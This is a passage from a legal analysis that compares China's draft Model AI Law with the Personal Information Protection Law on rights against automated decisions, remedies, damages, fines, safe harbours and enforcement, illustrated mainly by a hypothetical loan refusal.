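| Rejecting a decision | Individuals, if the impact is major and a program decides alone (Art. 24) | None | Individuals and organisations, if AI decides alone (Art. 35) |
| Having a human decide again | Not stated | None | Individuals and organisations, on request (Art. 35) |
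| Human supervision or takeover | Not stated | Duty on negative-list providers (Art. 50) | General duty (Art. 9); tools for users of critical AI (Art. 55) |

Zheng Zhifeng of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, who co-wrote the rival draft, has since defended its structure in *人工智能使用者的立法定位及其三维规制* (2025). He argues that any AI law should have a separate chapter on users' rights to information, equality, control and data. Refusal and takeover would fit naturally under the right to control. He argues that such a chapter would suit the aims of an AI law and show the world that China puts people first in governing AI.

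A separate chapter would make the rights easier to find, but it would still need to specify who holds them. Zheng also wants users to have duties of reasonable use, risk management and supervision, which suit a bank or hospital more than its customers. If the chapter gave control only to "users" in this sense, the bank could override the program but the applicant still could not. The rival draft's Article 35 is better on this point than the chapter's title because it refers to the people a decision affects.

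### The case against a broad right

Human review costs money. Consider a hypothetical lender that receives 100,000 applications a month and refuses 30,000. If a tenth of the refused applicants ask for review and each review takes 20 minutes, the lender needs 1,000 hours of work a month, or about seven full-time employees. Reviewing every application would take more than 33,000 hours. Large lenders could therefore probably afford a right to review on request, but compulsory review of every application could remove most of the benefit of automation.

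Small companies may find even the cheaper version difficult, since they need a competent reviewer even if few requests arrive. Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, who also helped to write the rival draft, warned in the symposium of 杨, 张 and colleagues that identical rules can give large firms an advantage, and proposed lighter duties for small ones. Lighter duties make sense for paperwork such as filing, but less so for the right to refuse an automated decision, because losing a job or a loan hurts just as much when the company responsible is small. A threshold based on the decision's impact would limit the cost without making a person's rights depend on the company's size.

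Delay is a more serious objection for some decisions. If refusing a decision immediately suspended it, a thief could lift a bank program's block on a suspicious payment by refusing it. The law could prevent this by keeping urgent decisions in force during a prompt review. The courier with a suspended account would then wait longer for relief, which is a good reason to set a deadline for the review.

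The hardest objection to a right to human review is that the human may be no better than the program. Reviewers can defer to the program's score, bring their own prejudices, or treat similar people differently. The right would not have helped Tang if it had led only to the platform's own reviewer, whose test the Beijing Internet Court found unscientific.

But a reviewer can be useful without having better general judgment than the program. The applicant whose record contains somebody else's late payments needs a person who can look at new evidence and change the result. The PIPL's right to correct inaccurate information (Article 46) may be enough if the bank then runs the program again, but not if the data are accurate and still misleading. For example, the applicant may have missed two payments while in hospital, and the program cannot take the hospital stay into account.

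## Complaints, compensation and penalties

If a bank turns down an applicant and will neither explain nor reconsider its decision, the applicant needs help from a regulator or a court. Version 1.0 of the Model AI Law provides for complaints to an AI authority, damages, lawsuits by prosecutors and fines. It lacks the PIPL's simplest remedy, which is a lawsuit to make a company honour a request. Its article on damages expressly covers the losses of people who never used the AI system, but the bank may not be among the companies that have to pay.

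| Route | Model AI Law 1.0 | PIPL |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the company | No general procedure | Request channel, reasons for any rejection, right to sue (Art. 50) |
| Complaint to a regulator | Anyone, about negative-list AI (Arts. 31, 32); general duty to handle complaints (Art. 51) | Anyone (Art. 65) |
| Damages | From developers and providers, with presumed fault (Art. 66) | From handlers, with presumed fault (Art. 69) |
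| Public interest litigation | Prosecutors, consumer organisations and bodies the AI authority chooses (Art. 67) | The same, but the cyberspace regulator chooses (Art. 70) |
| Highest fine | 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue (Art. 61) | 50 million yuan or 5% (Art. 66) |

### Asking the company, then the regulator

Article 50 of the PIPL requires a handler to give individuals a convenient way to exercise their rights, and to give reasons if it rejects a request. The individual can then sue. The loan applicant could ask the bank for an explanation and, if the bank refuses, ask a court to order one. Article 50 does not require financial loss for this lawsuit, which matters because applicants often cannot tell whether a decision wronged them until they have the explanation.

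Version 1.0 would require providers to tell users about their remedies, but it does not require providers to set up a channel for requests or expressly let users sue for an explanation. Users could complain about an unreasonable explanation. A court might also accept a claim based directly on Article 36, but the applicant would have to argue that the article allows such a claim, and might have to argue that they are a "user".

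Under Article 31 of the Model AI Law, anyone who discovers unlawful development or provision of negative-list AI may report it to the national AI authority, which must promptly verify and deal with the report. Article 32 lets anyone with doubts about such AI ask the authority for clarification. Neither article requires the person to be a user or to have suffered harm. Article 32 is especially useful to someone who suspects that a system is unfair but has no proof.

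Both articles cover only the negative list, which may not include credit scoring. For other systems, the applicant would have to rely on Article 51(6), which requires the authority to receive and process complaints about the development, provision and use of AI. Because this includes use, the applicant could complain about the bank even if the bank is only a user. But Article 51(6) describes one of the authority's tasks and gives the complainant no right to a result. The authority would have no deadline and no duty to tell the complainant what it decided, whereas Article 65 of the PIPL requires regulators to report the outcome.

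A single AI authority could make it easier to know where to complain. In Webster and Zhou's forum, Mingli Shi described privacy supervision in China as split among the cyberspace, market, industry and police authorities and various sector regulators, even though the PIPL gives the cyberspace regulator a coordinating role. Shi expected the same problem with AI unless the new authority received concrete powers and the existing bodies lost some of theirs. Without those changes, the new authority would be one more office where people might have to take their complaints.

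### What a claimant must prove

Under Article 66 of version 1.0, a developer or provider owes compensation if its AI infringes personal rights and interests, the infringement causes damage, and the developer or provider has failed to fulfil a duty under the law. It is not liable if it proves that it was not at fault.

Presumed fault usually helps claimants a great deal, because they cannot see how carefully a provider built or tested its system. It would help less here, because the claimant apparently has to prove a breach of duty first. A provider that ignored the bias controls in Article 37 has almost certainly been careless, so a claimant who proves the breach has also proved most of the fault. The presumption would matter mainly when the provider has an excuse. For example, a provider that failed to warn users about a cyberattack might claim that the attack had disabled its email, and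 it would have to prove that claim.

Under Article 69 of the PIPL, the individual must show that the processing infringed their rights in their personal information and caused harm. The handler must then prove that it was not at fault. The article has no separate condition about breach.

A court could narrow the gap by requiring the AI company to show that it met its duties. This would be fair because version 1.0 requires providers to keep automatic logs (Article 47) and store risk records for at least three years (Article 38). But no article gives an injured person access to these records. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the forum, observed that the draft would make AI development more transparent to the party-state, though not necessarily to the people.

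A company could also defend itself by showing that it followed technical standards. Wang and colleagues explain that China's recommended standards are voluntary, but following them can create a presumption of compliance or serve as favourable evidence in court. How much this should count depends on what the standard covers, since a cybersecurity certificate is no evidence that a credit model treats applicants fairly.

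### Whose losses count, and who pays

The second paragraph of Article 66 bases compensation on the losses of users "or affected individuals or organizations" (DigiChina's translation), or on what the company gained. If neither is easy to determine, the court sets an amount based on the circumstances. Because the paragraph covers affected individuals as well as users, both the applicant who filled in a paper form and the guarantor could claim.

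It is less clear whether organisations can claim compensation. The first paragraph requires an infringement of "personal" rights and interests, which most naturally means those of individuals. A small company that loses its credit line could argue that the second paragraph mentions organisations because they can claim too. The defendant could argue that an organisation's losses count only when an individual's rights have also been infringed, as when a chatbot defames a shop's owner and the shop loses customers. Both readings are plausible.

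The loan applicant's compensation is likely to be small. Suppose the applicant borrows 200,000 yuan elsewhere for a year after the refusal, at 9% interest instead of 5%. The loss is 8,000 yuan. If the software company earns a few yuan per assessment, compensation based on its gain would be even smaller.

The more serious limitation is that only developers and providers pay compensation under Article 66. If the bank is merely a user, the applicant cannot claim from it under this article, even though the bank made the decision. Article 7 makes users generally responsible for their own activities, but no rule makes them liable for damages. 刘 and 马 would give professional users of high-risk generative AI duties to manage risks and control the quality of their input data. Similar duties for a bank that uses a scoring system would make it easier to hold the bank to account, if the law also made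 users liable for breaching them.

### Three versions of the loan refusal

The applicant who lost 40 points for somebody else's late payments can easily prove that the mistake caused the loss, because the right record would have secured the loan. But on the literal reading of "user", Article 66 gives the applicant nothing. The software worked properly, so the software company did nothing wrong, and the bank is not liable. The PIPL protects the applicant much better. As the handler, the bank has a duty to keep personal information accurate and must prove that it was not at fault. It might succeed if a credit bureau supplied the wrong record and the bank had no reason to doubt it.

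The draft would help the applicant most if the record is right but a faulty software update deducts 40 points too many. The applicant could sue the bank under the PIPL, but the bank might prove that it tested the update sensibly and could not have found the error. The software company may not be a handler. Article 66 of the draft would let the applicant sue the software company, for example for failing to ensure that the system kept working as intended (Article 33).

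The hardest case is a model that is biased despite its makers' proper efforts to prevent it. For example, a lending model might underrate reliable borrowers from rural counties because few of them appear in the training data, and the usual tests might miss this. Article 37 requires developers to take necessary measures to effectively prevent harmful bias, and requires providers to manage their data for the same purpose. If the article requires only a proper effort, the companies have complied and a borrower's claim fails. If it requires a fair result, the bias is itself a breach. Article 8, which prohibits unreasonable differential treatment, supports the stricter reading. Even under that reading, the companies could avoid paying by proving that they were not at fault.

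The outcome would probably be the same under the PIPL. The first paragraph of Article 24 requires handlers to guarantee fair and just results from automated decisions. This is more clearly a duty about results, but Article 69 still lets a handler avoid damages if it was not at fault. The applicant would keep the rights to an explanation and to refuse a solely automated decision, since neither depends on fault.

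Only liability without fault would compensate this applicant. The argument for it is that the companies profit from the system and can spread the cost of its mistakes over all their customers. The argument against it is that they would pay for flaws that no available test could find, and might respond by lending less to the people they know least about. Under either law, the companies would find it difficult to prove they were not at fault if they kept using the system after learning of the bias, so a well-documented complaint by one applicant could help later applicants.

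### Lawsuits on behalf of many people

An applicant sees only their own refusal, so they cannot tell whether the model is biased. Suppose 600 of the lender's 30,000 monthly refusals are wrong because of bias, and each costs the applicant 8,000 yuan. The losses total 4.8 million yuan a month, but it would not make sense for any one applicant to hire a statistician to recover 8,000 yuan.

Article 67 of version 1.0 addresses this problem by allowing prosecutors, consumer organisations designated by law and organisations chosen by the AI authority to sue when a company provides AI unlawfully and infringes the rights of many individuals. Article 70 of the PIPL already allows similar lawsuits over personal information. The draft would extend them to harm that involves no personal information, such as when a defective navigation system endangers thousands of drivers. Article 67 would not clearly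 cover a bank that only uses AI, because it refers to providing AI.

Under both laws, applicants depend on an organisation's willingness to take up the case, because neither article lets them start such a lawsuit themselves. Neither article specifies how applicants would share any compensation.

### Fines and leniency

Article 61 of version 1.0 sets penalties for developers and providers that breach Articles 34 to 51. The authority would start by ordering corrections, issuing a warning, confiscating illegal gains and suspending or ending the service. A company that refused to make corrections could be fined up to 1 million yuan, and responsible staff 10,000 to 100,000 yuan each. In serious cases, the maximum fine would rise to 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue for the company, and 1 million yuan for individuals.

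Article 66 of the PIPL has almost the same structure, but its highest fine is 5% of revenue. A company with revenue of 10 billion yuan could be fined up to 500 million yuan under the PIPL and 400 million under the draft. Who can be fined matters more to the applicant than this difference. The PIPL covers the bank as a handler, while Article 61 of the draft covers only developing and providing AI. Article 61 also omits Article 8, so unreasonable differential treatment would lead to a fine only if it breached another article, such as Article 37.

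The applicant receives none of the money from fines, but fines can still help indirectly. Article 62 requires the authority to consider whether a company has taken steps to reduce the damage, so a company that expects a fine has a reason to reverse wrongful refusals quickly.

Article 69 of version 1.0 would weaken that incentive. If a company breaks the law but an evaluation finds its compliance programme effective, the authority must treat the breach as minor and exempt the company from punishment. In criminal cases, prosecutors could decline to prosecute on similar grounds or recommend a lighter sentence. Leniency is sensible in that a reformed company may protect future customers better than a fined one, but the article does not require the company to compensate anyone first. Making compensation a condition of leniency would fix this without weakening the reform much.

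The exemption covers only administrative and criminal liability, so the applicant could still claim damages under Article 66. The official record of a minor illegal act might help prove the breach.

### The safe harbour and whistleblowers in version 3.0

Version 1.0 has no general exemption from civil liability, although Article 56 allows reduced liability for companies in a supervised testing programme. Version 3.0 adds a "safe harbour" for generative AI. Zhou and colleagues describe it as a way to balance innovation with accountability, particularly where causation is uncertain or many parties contributed to the harm, but their summary does not give its conditions. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) says an updated scholars' proposal strengthens the safe harbour for providers' infringement liability. The article was published five days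 after the launch of 3.0 and presumably refers to that version.

In Chinese internet law, a safe harbour generally protects a service from liability for other people's content if the service takes necessary measures, such as removing the content, once notified. Xiong Qi (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, supports applying this approach to copyright claims against generative AI platforms. If a prompt reliably makes a model reproduce infringing content, he would count changing the model's parameters as a necessary measure.

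If version 3.0 uses a similar rule for other kinds of harm, it would narrow some victims' claims considerably. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a school that a job candidate has a conviction for fraud, and the school withdraws its offer. The candidate notifies the provider, which blocks the false answer. This would satisfy the safe harbour, so the provider would owe nothing for the lost job. Under version 1.0, if the candidate proved a breach of duty, the provider would have to prove that it was not at fault for the original answer. A safe harbour that instead required good precautions in advance would be much closer to this defence, so it would change victims' claims less.

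Scholars disagree about how much protection providers should have. Wang and Gu (2026), in *Typological Reconstruction of Safe Harbor Rules for Generative AI Service Providers*, argue that a uniform safe harbour does not work because the risk of infringement varies with the type of output. They consider the risk high when the output barely changes the user's input, and in those cases would require providers to warn of the risk and block infringing content promptly.

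Xu Wei (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, argues that providers are merely negligent when a model generates infringing content, and that such content usually reaches few people. He would therefore keep damages low, usually exclude compensation for mental distress, and exclude "downstream" losses that follow from the generated content. The candidate's lost job is probably a downstream loss, so Xu's approach could leave it uncompensated even without a safe harbour. A small audience does little to limit the harm when the one reader is an employer. Xu also proposes that providers send corrections to users who saw the false content, which might help the candidate more if the correction arrives before the school hires someone else.

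The safe harbour should not affect most loan applicants, because an ordinary credit model predicts risk and does not generate content. The safe harbour might apply if the bank used a language model to write its assessments. Even then, the applicant could use the PIPL against the bank unless the enacted AI law overrode it.

Version 3.0's protection for whistleblowers could help the applicant, because an engineer who has seen internal tests showing bias has the evidence that applicants lack. Under Article 31 of version 1.0, the engineer could report unlawful negative-list AI, but the article does not stop the company from firing them for it. How much the new protection helps would depend on details that Zhou and colleagues' summary leaves out, such as whether the protection covers AI outside the negative list and what happens if a report reveals trade secrets.

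### Enforcement so far

In 2023, Hunter Dorwart said that, to his knowledge, nobody had enforced the PIPL's rules on harmful automated decisions. Regulators and courts have dealt with algorithms in several ways, but three years after his remark there is still little public evidence of individuals successfully using Article 24 to obtain an explanation or refuse a decision.

Tang's case at the Beijing Internet Court is the clearest victory over an algorithm's decision, and Tang won it under a contract with the platform. A user surnamed Liang based a claim on a chatbot's promise, according to *AI“承诺”生成内容有误将赔偿* (2026) in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报. In June 2025, Liang asked the chatbot about applying to a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted it was right and offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It admitted the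 mistake after Liang supplied the university's own admissions information, and suggested suing. Liang sued the company behind the chatbot for 9,999 yuan.

The court held that the promise did not bind the company, since AI is not a legal person and cannot express an intention to enter into legal relations. The company also argued that it had taken proper care and that Liang had suffered no actual loss. If Liang could show a breach of duty, Article 66 of the draft would require the company to prove that it had taken proper care, but it would not help Liang prove a loss. The report does not describe Liang relying on the chatbot's answer before finding the correct information.

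In August 2025, the Supreme People's Court published six guiding cases on data rights, which lower courts should follow in similar cases. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology lists their subjects as data ownership, data products, personal information and the handover of platform accounts. The two cases it describes in detail are disputes between companies, one over copied short videos and the other over CVs moved between recruitment websites, and neither involves a person challenging an automated decision.

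China now has several rules against algorithmic price discrimination, such as charging a loyal customer more for the same hotel room. Article 24 of the PIPL already prohibits unreasonable price differences. Hui (2025), in *News From Around the World*, notes that Article 21 of the 2022 algorithm rules also bars companies from using customers' preferences and habits to treat them worse. Wang and colleagues add that data regulations in force since January 2025 cover algorithmic discrimination by large platforms, and three government agencies issued rules on platform pricing in December 2025. More rules may help regulators, but that does not mean overcharged customers get their money back.

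Regulators can act on a large scale. 中国信息通信研究院 reports that the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and 960,000 pieces of unlawful content. The second phase focused on problems such as rumours, pornography and impersonation. Other campaigns have covered the abuse of algorithms, but the institute gives no figures for explanations obtained or decisions reversed.

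Audits may do more to uncover routine breaches. In February 2025, the cyberspace regulator issued detailed rules for the compliance audits that the PIPL requires, including how often companies must conduct them and how they choose auditors. A competent auditor could discover that a bank ignores every request for an explanation, which no single applicant could know. Article 46 of the draft would add an audit of each provider's input data, models and outputs at least every two years. These audits would be more useful to applicants who could see the findings, but the article does not require providers to publish them.
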